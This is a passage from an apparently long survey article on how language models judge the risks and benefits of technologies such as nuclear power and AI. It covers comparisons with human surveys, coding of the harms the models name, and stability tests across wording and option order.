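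The coefficients that turn an embedding into a predicted risk rating come from people's ratings, so the embedding alone doesn't contain a view about nuclear energy. If the researchers had fitted the formula to the ratings of nuclear engineers, the same embedding might have predicted a low risk. Gürkan and Suchow (2023) use this property in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, fitting separate coefficients on the same embeddings for groups of people who disagree. Their method can therefore predict that one group will consider a technology dangerous and another will consider it safe.

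A chatbot can predict how people would rate a technology or give its own judgement, so the wording of the question has to make clear which is wanted. "How risky do most people think nuclear power is?" calls for a prediction, while "How risky is nuclear power?" calls for a judgement. A model could predict widespread fear of nuclear power and still rate the risk as low, which the death rates in the first section would support. Close agreement with the public's risk ratings is therefore a good result for a prediction but not necessarily for a judgement.

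### Technologies other than AI

It is hard to find studies that ask language models for their own ratings of nuclear power, genetically modified crops, gene editing or vaccines. None of the studies described here covers geoengineering or social media. The closest evidence comes from models that answer on behalf of people.

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 people in the United States about 500 questions each. The team then gave a model, usually GPT-4.1-mini, one person's answers to most of the questions and asked it to answer the rest as that person would. These "digital twins" scored 71.7% on the team's accuracy measure, compared with 59.2% for random guessing. People who answered the same questions again at least about two weeks later scored 81.7% against their own earlier answers. The twins therefore closed a little over half the gap between random guessing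 and people's consistency with themselves.

In one test, people and their twins rated the risks and benefits of bicycles, alcohol, chemical plants and pesticides. People's ratings showed the inverse relation between risk and benefit for every item except bicycles. The twins' ratings also tended in that direction, but the correlation was statistically significant for only one of the four items. The model reproduced much of what these people would say, but did not fully reproduce how their judgements of risk and benefit were related.

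Another test concerned an imaginary vaccine that prevented a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it, but the vaccine carried a 5% chance of death. About 45% of people refused it, compared with 4% of their twins, even though the model was instructed to answer as those particular people. Toubia and colleagues suggest that models may trust medicine more than people do. The model may also have simply compared 5% with 10%.

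The World Values Survey, an international study of people's values and beliefs, asks about science and technology in general. Its questions include whether they make life healthier and easier, whether people rely too much on science and too little on faith, and whether the world is better or worse off overall because of science and technology.

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) had ten models answer the survey as people from ten countries, using six prompts for each country. They then compared the models' consensus answer to each question with the human consensus. On science and technology, the answers matched on 36% of questions in five ethnically diverse countries, including the United States and Mexico, and on 48% in five more homogeneous ones, including Germany and Japan. On corruption, they matched on 80% and 88% of questions, respectively.

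Answers were rounded to the nearest point on the scale, and only exact matches counted. On a ten-point scale, if people's answer was 8, a 7 from the models was as much a mismatch as a 2. The low scores therefore don't show whether the models overestimated or underestimated people's enthusiasm for science.

The models also agreed with one another more than people did. A single underlying pattern of answers explained 20 percentage points more of the variation among models than among people in the diverse countries, and 15 points more in the others. Some of this agreement came from the choice of models, because five of the ten belonged to the Qwen family and two to the Llama family. Still, a model used to gauge a country's public opinion about technology may describe a consensus that doesn't exist there.

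Imitation may also work less well in some languages. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) put 94 questions from the survey to GPT-4o in various languages and asked it to answer as a citizen of the relevant country. Its error rate was more than five times as high in the languages with the least online text as in those with the most. That figure combines science and technology with ten other topics, such as religion and migration.

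All these studies used models that are now dated and asked them to answer in an assigned role. Researchers could learn more about a model's own judgment by asking it, without giving it a nationality, whether the world is better off because of science and technology.

### Five models on AI and sustainability

Bush and colleagues gave the same questionnaires about AI to language models and to 105 people recruited through social media. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, LLaMA 3.3 and Mistral Large, all since superseded, and gave each model every questionnaire 100 times. All the questionnaires used Likert scales, which are fixed sets of ordered answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

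The first questionnaire asked how AI will affect each of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals over the next ten years. These goals include ending poverty, improving education and protecting the climate. The scale ran from 1 (very negative impact) to 6 (very positive impact), so anything above 3.5 is favourable. The budget task from the first section is shown alongside. In that task, the models divided one million between a greener supply chain and AI for advertising.

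| | AI's average effect on the 17 goals | Budget for AI advertising |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5.01 | 272,500 |
| GPT-4o | 4.77 | 399,500 |
| Claude | 4.70 | 376,500 |
| DeepSeek | 4.66 | 459,000 |
| Mistral | 4.16 | 401,000 |
| People | 4.57 | not reported |

On average, both people and models expected AI to help. Three of the five models were within 0.2 points of the human average, while LLaMA was clearly above it and Mistral clearly below. In all 100 runs, LLaMA gave the highest possible rating for clean energy, industry and sustainable cities.

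The goal of reducing inequalities had the models' lowest average rating, 2.83. Bush and colleagues describe this as around the neutral point, but it is on the negative side of 3.5. People also rated this goal lowest, but their average was 3.92, on the positive side. Comparing only the rankings would miss this difference, because the goal came last in both.

GPT-4o's answers are the hardest to reconcile. It rated AI's effect on clean energy at 5.88 out of 6. But on a second questionnaire, it averaged 2.86, or mild disagreement, on eight statements about whether AI and sustainability are compatible, such as "AI and sustainability efforts can be mutually reinforcing". That was the lowest average of the five models, while LLaMA's was 5.52. GPT-4o also agreed most with statements that the two conflict, such as "AI will hinder sustainable development", averaging 3.60.

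GPT-4o's answers seem more likely to reflect the different forms of the two questionnaires, one of which asked for a forecast and the other for agreement with a statement, than a consistent view of AI. Someone could consistently expect AI to improve factories and schools while worrying that its data centres use too much electricity, but that position doesn't fit well with a near-perfect score for clean energy. A user who saw only one of the questionnaires would have called GPT-4o an optimist or a sceptic, depending on which one it was. Bush and colleagues also report that some of their scales had low reliability when models answered them, meaning that items meant to measure the same attitude did not correlate well.

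The instructions may also have distorted the ratings. The prompt banned explanations, certain words and "any negative sentences on the subject of the prompt". The researchers added this last rule to stop replies such as "I cannot answer this". But a model could also interpret it as a ban on saying anything negative about AI, and would then have avoided "Very negative impact", which was one of the permitted answers.

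Reading the rule this way would push up the ratings for the 17 goals. The effect on the statement that AI will hinder sustainable development is less clear, because agreeing is negative about AI, but "strongly disagree" is itself a negative phrase. The rule did not suppress all criticism, since the models still rated AI's effect on inequality below neutral and GPT-4o doubted that AI and sustainability are compatible. All five models received the same rule, but some may have followed it more literally than others, which could explain some of the differences between them. The comparison with people is the most vulnerable to this effect. Running the questionnaire again with "Do not refuse to answer" in place of the rule would show how much the rule changed the answers.

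Bush and colleagues also contrast people's varied answers with the uniform answers of most models. People's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.77, while the models' overall averages varied between runs by only 0.06 to 0.39. But the first figure reflects differences among people and goals, while the second reflects how much one model's average changes when it answers again. It would be fairer to have each person fill in the questionnaire several times, or to compare the spread among people with the spread among many models.

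The models and people disagreed more clearly about institutions. GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek expressed the most confidence in governments and technology companies to develop AI in the interest of sustainable development. People trusted those two least and preferred universities and international research organisations. Since technology companies trained the models, this result is worth checking with newer models.

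Bush and colleagues take the budget task as a sign that the questionnaire results carry over to practical decisions, but the table gives little support for this. LLaMA was the most optimistic about AI and gave it the least money, while Mistral was the least optimistic and gave it the second-largest sum, after DeepSeek. Five models are too few to establish a pattern. The AI spending in the task was also for advertising, and a model could rate AI highly for clean energy but see little point in better adverts. Every model gave more to sustainability than to AI, but this is better evidence of how they judge supply chains and advertising than of how they judge AI in general.

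### Artificial general intelligence

*Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis in Socially Important Issues* (Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa, 2025) found a larger gap between models and people in their attitudes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could learn and apply knowledge across many fields as people do. The study put 39 questions to seven models in three rounds between December 29, 2023 and January 1, 2024. The questions covered excitement, trust, safety, jobs, privacy and the effects of AGI on problems such as poverty, with answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

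The seven models averaged 3.77, and all of them scored on the positive side of the midpoint, 3. GPT-4 had the highest score, 4.12, and Google's Bard had the lowest, 3.32. Three groups of people, 337 in total and mostly from Serbia, averaged 2.97.

The models' ranking is uncertain because their answers changed from round to round. PPLX-70B's total score changed by 16 points over the three rounds, or 0.41 per question. GPT-4's changed by 0.26 per question, so its lead of 0.01 over a much smaller Mistral model is too small to be meaningful. But the gap between models and people, 0.80, is about twice the largest of these changes, so random variation is unlikely to explain it.

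The choice of people could explain some of the difference. Two of the groups came from university networks, and the mostly female group scored 2.75, compared with 3.07 for the mostly male one. The models answered in English, while most of the people probably answered in Serbian, since the team had translated the survey. Some questions, such as those about AGI and jobs, also mean less when a model answers them, because a person who worries about this may have a job to lose.

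These models are now several generations old, and newer evidence on one question gives a different picture. Kauk took the question about extinction risk word for word from a 2023 survey, in which 1,321 AI researchers answered it. The median answer was 10% for the models and 5% for the researchers, so by that measure current models are more pessimistic than the experts were. They are more optimistic if we compare means, which were 10.2% for the models and 16.2% for the researchers, because some researchers gave very high estimates.

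The spread of answers differed even more than the averages. The middle 90% of researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%, while the middle 90% of models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Someone who asked several chatbots would get roughly the same number from each and could easily conclude that experts agree.

### Models and the wider public

Survey companies often ask the public about AI, but rarely with the wording researchers use to question models. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. They found that 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% felt worried about the potential risks, so at least 47% felt both.

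People can see both benefits and risks in chatbots, but those who see more of one tend to see less of the other. This inverse relation still appears when the survey compares groups. Regular chatbot users were more likely than others to be enthusiastic and less likely to be worried, and so were men compared with women.

Respondents also placed themselves on a slider from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms). The average was 56.7, which is slightly favourable. To compare this with the two studies of models, one can convert their scales so that the lowest answer is 0 and the highest is 100.

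| Subject | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (Bojić and colleagues) | 49 | 58 to 78 |
| AI's effect on 17 UN goals (Bush and colleagues) | 71 | 63 to 80 |
| Benefits and harms of chatbots (Enock and Margetts) | 57 | not asked |

The human averages range from 49 to 71. That 22-point difference is larger than the 20-point gap between the average model and the average person in the AGI study. Comparing the models' scores on AGI with people's scores on the UN goals would make most of the models look less favourable to AI than people are, although the first row of the table shows the opposite.

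These surveys differed in several ways at once. AGI was hypothetical and, to many people, threatening, while most of the British respondents had used chatbots. The UN questionnaire asked about effects on particular goals, such as clean water, so respondents could ignore anything outside the list. The earliest and latest surveys were also about two years apart, and AI changed a great deal in that time.

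The results also depend on who was sampled. Enock and Margetts recruited online, and 93% of their respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 study by Ipsos for the BBC. About 68% used one at least weekly, compared with 35% in the Ipsos study. Regular users scored nearly 19 points higher on the slider than other people, so a sample with the Ipsos share of regular users would average about six points less, or roughly 50, which is evenly balanced rather than slightly favourable.

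Models' answers should be compared separately with American opinion. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which people in the United States generally expected more benefits than harms from AI, but that survey is too old to compare with current models.

The British slider would be easy to use with a language model, because it is about benefits and harms and doesn't refer to the respondent's feelings. The statements about enthusiasm and worry would work less well, since a chatbot's choice of "strongly agree" for "I feel worried" may only reflect how its developers trained it to talk about feelings.

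## Sorting the benefits and harms that models name

A language model that writes three paragraphs about social media has to name some benefits and harms and leave out others, so its text gives researchers detail that a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't. They can count the effects it names and compare the counts with another source, such as newspapers or an expert report. This method works for any technology, but almost all the published counts are of the harms of AI.

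### From answers to counts

The researcher first collects many answers to the same question, because each answer names only a few effects, and which ones it names depends partly on chance. The researcher then splits every answer into single claims, each about one effect on one group of people. This invented answer contains several claims: "Nuclear power emits very little carbon dioxide and spares people the air pollution from coal. New reactors are expensive, which can raise bills, and their waste stays dangerous for thousands of years."

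| Claim | Benefit or harm | Type of effect | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emits very little carbon dioxide | Benefit | Climate | Everyone, including future generations |
| Avoids air pollution from coal | Benefit | Health | People living near coal plants |
| Can raise bills | Harm | Cost | Electricity customers |
| Leaves dangerous waste | Harm | Safety | Future generations |

Even four claims call for decisions. The high price of reactors could count as a separate harm to whoever builds them, and waste could go under "environment" instead of "safety". Researchers therefore write down their rules and have two people code the same claims independently. A common measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

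α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the share of claims on which the coders disagree, and Dₑ is the share of disagreements expected from pairing all their codes at random. Suppose two coders sort ten harms of nuclear power into cost, safety and environment, and disagree about two claims on waste, so Dₒ is 0.2. Of their 20 codes, 8 are cost, 6 are safety and 6 are environment, so two codes drawn at random match with a probability of (8·7 + 6·5 + 6·5) / (20·19), or 0.305. Dₑ is therefore 0.695, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.695, or 0.71. A rule that waste always counts as safety would resolve both disagreements.

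Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, coded harms of AI from news articles in 27 countries. They began with 16 categories from an existing list based on government and company policies. The coders put harms that fitted none of these under "other", then looked for new categories among them. They found 16 more, including environmental damage, threats to human existence and over-reliance on AI, which would not have been counted separately under the original list. Agreement between the two coders on 1,060 harms had an alpha of 0.97.

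The full collection contained 47,731 harms, so GPT-4o coded the rest, much less reliably. Its F1 score, which combines the share of a category's harms that the coder finds with the share of its labels that are right, was 0.60 out of 1. It put 14.6% of the test harms in a clearly wrong category. The team reported results only for the six of its 12 broad categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the harms. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study by the same three researchers, GPT-4o scored 0.90 with a simpler list of seven categories. Broad categories seem to make automatic coding more reliable, but they hide detail.

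Percentages also depend on what the researcher divides by. In the 27-country study, economic harms appeared in about 25% of the articles that reported harm. Articles that reported harm averaged almost three harms each, so if none named more than one economic harm, economic harms would make up only about 9% of all harms named. A reader who compared the 25% with another study's share of all harms would see a difference even if the two studies had found the same thing.

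The last step is to compare the model's shares with those of the reference set. One simple measure of mismatch is

M = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

where pₖ is the share of category k in the model's answers and qₖ is its share in the reference set. Suppose a model's harms of nuclear power are 50% cost, 30% safety and 20% environment, while those in a parliamentary report are 30%, 40% and 30%. M is then half of 20 + 10 + 10, or 20%. A fifth of the model's mentions would have to move to another category to match the report.

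### Attention and value weight

An effect's share of mentions measures how often models bring it up, which is different from how much weight they give it. A model might mention the cost of reactors in every answer and nuclear weapons in one answer out of twenty, yet still judge that the danger of weapons outweighs everything else whenever it comes up. An effect can also get many mentions because training texts discuss it often or because it is easy to explain in a sentence.

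To find out how much weight each benefit or harm has in a model's verdict on a technology, a researcher needs the verdict as well as the list. One option is to change a single harm and ask again, for example by asking about nuclear power and telling the model to assume that the waste problem has been solved. If the verdict barely changes, waste had little weight in it, however often the model mentioned waste.

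Leaving out a harm still matters, because users may not consider it on their own. *Large Language Models as Information Sources* (2025) includes omission and misplaced priorities among the faults that fact-checking alone cannot address. For example, an answer about nuclear power could leave out waste even if every sentence in it were true.

### Harms of AI in model output and in the news

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) reports the most direct comparison of this kind. The researchers collected 91,930 articles about AI that 266 news sites in 30 countries published between January 2020 and June 2023. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, summarised the harms in each article and wrote a description of the technology that left out anything negative. This produced 37,689 pairs of one description and one harm.

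The team set aside 514 of these pairs as a test. GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, received only the descriptions and had to name one negative impact of each technology in a single sentence. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 and the base version of Mistral-7B on 32,035 of the remaining pairs to produce the harm that a newspaper had reported. The table shows four of the ten categories and the mismatch M calculated from all ten.

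| Type of harm | News | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-3 trained on news | Mistral-7B trained on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as disinformation and bias | 42.0% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| Economic, such as job losses | 9.9% | 24.5% | 33.5% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| Governance, such as a lack of regulation | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.4% |
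| Mismatch with the news (M) | | 27.6% | 27.0% | 12.6% | 10.5% |

The share of harms that were economic was about two and a half times as large in GPT-4's output as in the news, and more than three times as large in Mistral-7B-Instruct's. Governance problems were almost absent from the models' output. The news set and each model's output contain 514 harms, so chance would typically shift a share by only about two percentage points, too little to explain these gaps. Differences in the smallest categories are less certain. For example, GPT-4 never named accidents caused by self-driving cars or drones, but only six of the 514 news harms were of that kind.

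Training GPT-3 and Mistral-7B on news brought the harms they named much closer to those in the news. Two random samples of about 500 harms from the same newspapers would differ by about 6%, so a mismatch of 10.5% is not far from the best possible result. This is roughly as expected, because the training and test harms came from the same collection. The result shows that the models learned what newspapers report, not that they can foresee harm. Training also had a drawback, as about 15% of the retrained GPT-3's sentences and 9% of the retrained Mistral-7B's did not describe a negative impact, while every sentence from GPT-4 did.

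Allaham and Diakopoulos compared the models using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all categories are equally common and rises as a few categories dominate. It was 0.51 for the news, 0.55 for GPT-4 and 0.58 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. These values are close together because the coefficient doesn't depend on which categories dominate. If a model's shares matched those of the news, but with societal and economic harms swapped, its coefficient would be the same as the news coefficient.

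A shorter paper on the same experiment, *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024), gives examples of the models' answers, which are all reasonable but incomplete. For driverless cars, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct both named job losses among taxi and truck drivers, while the Mistral-7B trained on news named accidents. For researchers who write papers with ChatGPT, GPT-4 named a decline in critical thinking, while the news-trained model named doubts about the text's authenticity.

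The design of the experiment probably explains part of the gap. The models could name only one harm per technology, while the articles averaged more than two. A model that always ranked job losses first and crashes second would therefore never name crashes. The prompt also asked for a negative impact "of this technology", so a model that took the question literally would leave out a lack of regulation, which is a gap in the law. Asking for the five most serious harms would show whether a model omits crashes and lack of regulation altogether or just ranks them lower.

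Repetitions of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. The percentages therefore show how two old models answered one prompt, and today's chatbots may answer differently. The same group's 2025 studies used a language model to sort news stories and did not test which harms it would name on its own.

### News as a selective reference

Newspapers are selective about what they report, so a model that matched their coverage perfectly would be selective in the same ways. About 40% of the articles in the 2024 collection came from the United States, and all were in English. Allaham and Diakopoulos point out that the news categories do not include alienation and loss of agency, which researchers list among the harms of AI. Training on news is therefore unlikely to teach a model to name these harms.

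Incident databases are especially likely to miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children and AI from three public databases, which rely mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports. According to the paper, these databases probably undercount emotional dependence and subtle persuasion because such harms rarely produce a single event to report. A model that named dependence on chatbots more often than newspapers do might therefore be closer to the truth, even though it would match the news less closely.

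The comparison also depends on which newspapers are used. Allaham and colleagues compared articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles and 25.1% of Israeli ones. A model that mentioned such harms in a third of its answers would seem to mention them too rarely if compared with the South African articles, but too often if compared with the Israeli ones.

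American outlets also differed by political leaning. Misuse of AI by malicious actors appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2% of those from left-leaning ones. This category combines different harms, since right-leaning outlets often wrote about governments using AI to promote left-wing ideas, while left-leaning outlets often wrote about AI spreading far-right content.

Researchers could reduce the problem by using several references that miss different harms. A survey like the one by Mun and colleagues, which asked members of the public to name harms in their own words, would pick up worries that never make the news. If a model mentions a harm less often than newspapers, experts and the public all do, that is stronger evidence of an omission than a comparison with newspapers alone.

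### The values models put first

Researchers can also ask a model directly what matters most. Its reply is still only a statement, but it is closer to a value weight than a count of mentions is. *Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) asked language models questions about AI from a 2022 survey of 140 AI practitioners and 607 people chosen to represent the US population.

The team first tested 23 models for stability. Fifteen went on to the first three tasks, and the eight most stable also did a fourth. The detailed results cover these eight, which include OpenAI's o1-preview, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The results therefore describe models with consistent answers, whereas several of the smaller models had chosen values almost at random.

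In the first task, models picked the five most important values for AI from a list of 12. Across 50 runs per model, they picked fairness 99% of the time, safety 98%, transparency 97%, accountability 94% and privacy 88%. Human autonomy came sixth, at 12%. The AI practitioners had the same top five. The US sample had performance (how well the system works) in place of fairness, but the other four were the same.

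In the second task, the models rated the importance of seven values for AI in medicine, banking, marketing and streaming. They rated performance highest and human autonomy lowest, with safety second lowest. Both groups of people rated privacy highest. Performance had not been in the top five when the models had to choose, but in this task they could rate every value highly.

In the third task, the models were asked to choose between competing values, such as more privacy or better performance. They generally put privacy and fairness ahead of performance, and safety ahead of autonomy and transparency. When fairness conflicted with privacy, three of the eight models gave no clear preference in more than half of their answers.

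Yamani and colleagues conclude that the models are generally closer to AI practitioners than to the US public. They measured closeness with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Averaging their published figures for the eight models gives more mixed results.

| Task | Correlation with US sample | Correlation with AI practitioners |
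|---|---|---|
| Picking five values | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Rating importance | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Resolving conflicts | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Only the first task shows a clear difference. In the second, the average model was slightly closer to the public, and in the third, the public and AI practitioners largely agreed. The evidence that models share practitioners' priorities therefore comes mostly from one question about abstract values. The comparison also uses opinions from 2022, before most people had tried a chatbot.

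The fourth task tested whether the models applied the values they had stated. The models ranked requirements for four pieces of software: a glucose monitor for people with diabetes, a system that predicts credit card defaults, one that predicts whether a playlist will succeed, and one that places advertisements. Each requirement expressed one of six values. Yamani and colleagues compared each value's position in this ranking with its position in the second task, and found that 78% of positions differed by no more than two places.

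Two places is a wide margin when there are only six positions. Two random rankings of six values would put a given value within two places 67% of the time, and in exactly the same place 16.7% of the time. The models' exact match rate was 17.7%, so the importance ratings were a poor guide to which requirements a model would put first.

Some of the differences followed a pattern. Most models did not rate safety as extremely important for marketing or streaming, but they ranked safety requirements high in both. They rated transparency highly for banking but ranked the transparency requirement low. Models favored privacy and fairness over performance in the direct conflicts, but ranked performance first or second among the requirements for the glucose monitor, the playlist predictor and the advertising system.

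These differences don't prove that the stated values had no effect on the rankings. A performance requirement for a glucose monitor also protects safety, because wrong readings can injure the user. The models may have ranked the requirements by what each system needed most. The wording of the requirements could also have affected the rankings, since o1-mini, one of the eight models tested, wrote the first drafts. Researchers have found other gaps between models' stated values and their choices in tasks that separate the values more clearly.

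The models put human autonomy low in every ranking that included it. News coverage also gives related harms little space. In the six-country study, over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency together formed the least reported category, at 9.3% of articles. A model's answer about the harms of AI may therefore include much more about bias and privacy than about people gradually handing over their decisions to AI, though nobody seems to have tested this with current models.

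### Technical fixes and other omissions

Studies that sort the harms models name for nuclear power, social media or gene editing are hard to find. The closest work is on environmental problems, where researchers prompt models to recommend solutions and assign blame.

Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia and his students asked four chatbots about the causes, consequences and solutions of nine environmental problems. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, he reports that the chatbots mostly proposed mild measures, such as wider use of sustainable technology and more public education, and avoided radical ones, such as giving up the pursuit of endless economic growth. They blamed governments far more often than businesses or financial organisations. They often mentioned the vulnerability of Indigenous groups but rarely that of women or Black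 people, and nearly all their answers left out the term "environmental justice".

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reports a related gap in conservation. Its announcement, *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise*, describes the agency's research on how chatbots' answers deal with debates about justice in conservation. Both studies concern whose interests and knowledge get into an answer. A researcher who coded only the type of effect, and not the people affected, would miss this.

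The UBC study gives stronger evidence that models are cautious than that they prefer technology, since public education is a mild proposal but not a technical fix. The missing proposals also show bias only if a good answer would include them, and economists and activists disagree about whether economic growth has to end. A stronger test would code each proposed solution as a technology, a tax, a law or a change in habits, and compare each category's share with its share in an official assessment of the same problem.

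If models lean towards technical solutions, the harm would come from what those solutions displace. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on the environmental risks of AI, describes "digital solutionism", the belief that technology can solve social and environmental problems without deeper changes to the economy or to consumption. It argues that this belief draws money and political attention away from other measures, such as producing and consuming less. AI can also help prolong an existing system by making it more efficient, as when it improves fossil fuel extraction.

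Models could have learned such a tendency from people. *The ethics in sustainable AI*, a review of academic work on AI's environmental footprint, finds that many articles reduce the problem to carbon emissions from electricity and then propose technical tools to measure or cut them. A model trained on this literature would probably answer the same way, even if its developers had no preference for technical solutions.

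Fixed questions give a different impression of the models. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models questions from a German survey on environmental attitudes. Nineteen scored above the average German on both environmental concern and pro-environmental beliefs, and only four scored below on both. One of the ten statements about beliefs was that environmental problems can be solved only by fundamentally reorganising the economy and people's way of life.

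A model could agree with that statement in a survey and still never suggest such a reorganisation unprompted. The two studies would then be consistent, because one measures what models endorse and the other measures what they bring up. But Kunkel and colleagues' score averages all ten statements, so a model could also score well by agreeing with milder ones, such as the statement that every individual has a responsibility to future generations.

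The same study includes a rare measurement of how much harm models attribute to something other than AI. When asked what one tonne of carbon dioxide costs society, most models gave between 50 and 200 euros. The German Environment Agency's estimate was 300 euros. Eleven models gave about 100 euros or less, close to the roughly 73 euros that a permit to emit a tonne cost in the European Union in 2025. These models may have repeated the market price, which reflects the supply of permits and can be far below the cost of the damage.

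A model that uses the lower figure would understate the harm of coal power, and so understate the advantage of nuclear and solar. The agency's figure also contains a value judgement. It discounts future damage by 1% a year, so damage a century from now counts a little over a third as much as damage today. A lower rate would raise the cost. Kunkel and colleagues also advise caution about all monetary answers. When they asked how much the models would invest to preserve ecosystems, the same model's answer could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question used billions or trillions.

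## Testing whether wording, order and role change the verdict

If a model favours nuclear power only when the question mentions it first, its answer is weak evidence of how it judges nuclear power. A stability test checks for such problems by keeping the list of technologies fixed, changing one part of how the question is asked, and comparing the new ranking with the original. If two things change at once, it is hard to know which one affected the answer, as with GPT-4o's differing answers on two questionnaires about AI.

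### One change at a time

| What changes | Original | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | "Nuclear power or solar power?" | "Solar power or nuclear power?" |
| Paraphrase | "Which is better for society?" | "Which does society more good?" |
| Direction | "Which is most beneficial?" | "Which is most harmful?" |
| Answer format | Choose one of two | Rate each from 1 to 7 |
| Permission to decline | Two options only | Adds "about equal" and "it depends" |
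| Reasoning | Off | On |
| Role | None | "You advise an energy ministry." |
| Language | English | French |

The researcher also repeats the original question several times, because chance alone will move some technologies up or down. Kendall's τ, introduced in the second section, can then compare the new ranking with the original. With C concordant pairs (in the same order in both rankings), D discordant pairs and n technologies, the formula is

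τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Suppose the original ranking is vaccines, solar panels, nuclear power, smartphones, social media. Rewording the question moves nuclear power ahead of solar panels and social media ahead of smartphones. Eight of the ten pairs keep their order and two reverse, so Kendall's τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

With five technologies, a random ranking would reach at least 0.6 about 12% of the time, because 14 of the 120 possible orders agree with the original at least that well. With thirty technologies, 95% of random rankings fall between about −0.25 and 0.25, so 0.6 would be clear evidence of a shared order.

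The agreement between repeated runs of the original question is the baseline for judging whether a paraphrase changes the ranking. If two runs of the original have a Kendall's τ of 0.85 and the paraphrase also agrees with them at 0.85, the paraphrase has had no visible effect, but agreement of only 0.4 would be a visible effect. Kendall's τ counts a swap between first and second place the same as one between 29th and 30th, so it helps to list the technologies that moved.

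### Order and paraphrase

The effects of presentation are easiest to see when neither option is better. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. For each kind of item, they showed each model 200 pairs in both orders, with 50 paraphrases of a question such as "Which of these two names do you prefer?", for a total of 20,000 choices.

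Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name it saw 82% of the time. A model that picks the same name in both orders would choose the first one 50% of the time, so Haiku must have switched to whichever name came first in at least 64% of pairs. The other four models chose the first name between 51% and 57% of the time. With cities, GPT-5 Mini chose the first option only 39% of the time, although it had shown almost no order effect with names. A researcher therefore can't assume that a model's order effect on one subject will be the same for technologies.

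Some preferences did not depend on order. All five models favoured the larger of two numbers, in 70% to 79% of choices, and names that were popular for babies in 2020. Repeating the questions does not remove such preferences, no matter how often it is done. Similar ones could affect a ranking of technologies, for example if a model responded differently to "nuclear energy" and "atomic power". Asking the question under both names would reveal the difference.

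When asked "which one would you put first?", one of the 50 paraphrases, models overwhelmingly chose the name that came first in the alphabet or the number that came first on the number line. In a separate check on numbers, this wording produced almost perfectly consistent choices. Reversing 0.2% of them would have made them all fit a single ranking, compared with a third for "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" The most consistent question therefore measured something other than preference. Similarly, "Which technology would you put first?" could produce a consistent ranking of technologies by age.

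*Utility Engineering* (2025), by contrast, reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave similar rankings when "Which option do you prefer?" became "Which of these choices would you select?", and when the labels A and B became Red and Blue or 1 and 2. This is compatible with the earlier results, because a ranking can stay similar even when some individual choices change, and wording can matter more when the options are evenly matched, as two baby names are. A comparison of vaccines with social media should therefore be fairly stable, and more stable than a comparison of solar with wind power.

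*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) includes a rare test with an energy technology. Adding a neutral passage about energy to the prompt raised the probability of choosing wind by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to 8.3), and adding an unrelated passage lowered it by 0.5 points (95% interval −2.5 to 1.6). Neither change is distinguishable from zero, although the first interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect.

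*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), the standard earlier study, is more reassuring than the work on baby names. It tested GPT-4o and several large open models on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics, and compared their answers across paraphrases, related questions, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and four languages. The models were fairly consistent across all four kinds of variation. On paraphrases and related questions, the two measures with a human comparison, large models were about as consistent as the 165 human participants. They were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as national parks, so their answers about nuclear power would probably be less stable than their answers about refrigeration.

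Moore and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much the probabilities a model gives its possible answers differ between versions of a question. By this measure, a model that splits evenly between "yes" and "no" on every paraphrase is perfectly consistent, even though it has no verdict. This may partly explain why models without post-training scored as more consistent than their chatbot versions. GPT-4 wrote the questions and classified the topics as controversial or uncontroversial. A direct replication with current models is hard to find, but newer tests of single factors, including the ones on names and on language, have more mixed results.

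### The reversal check

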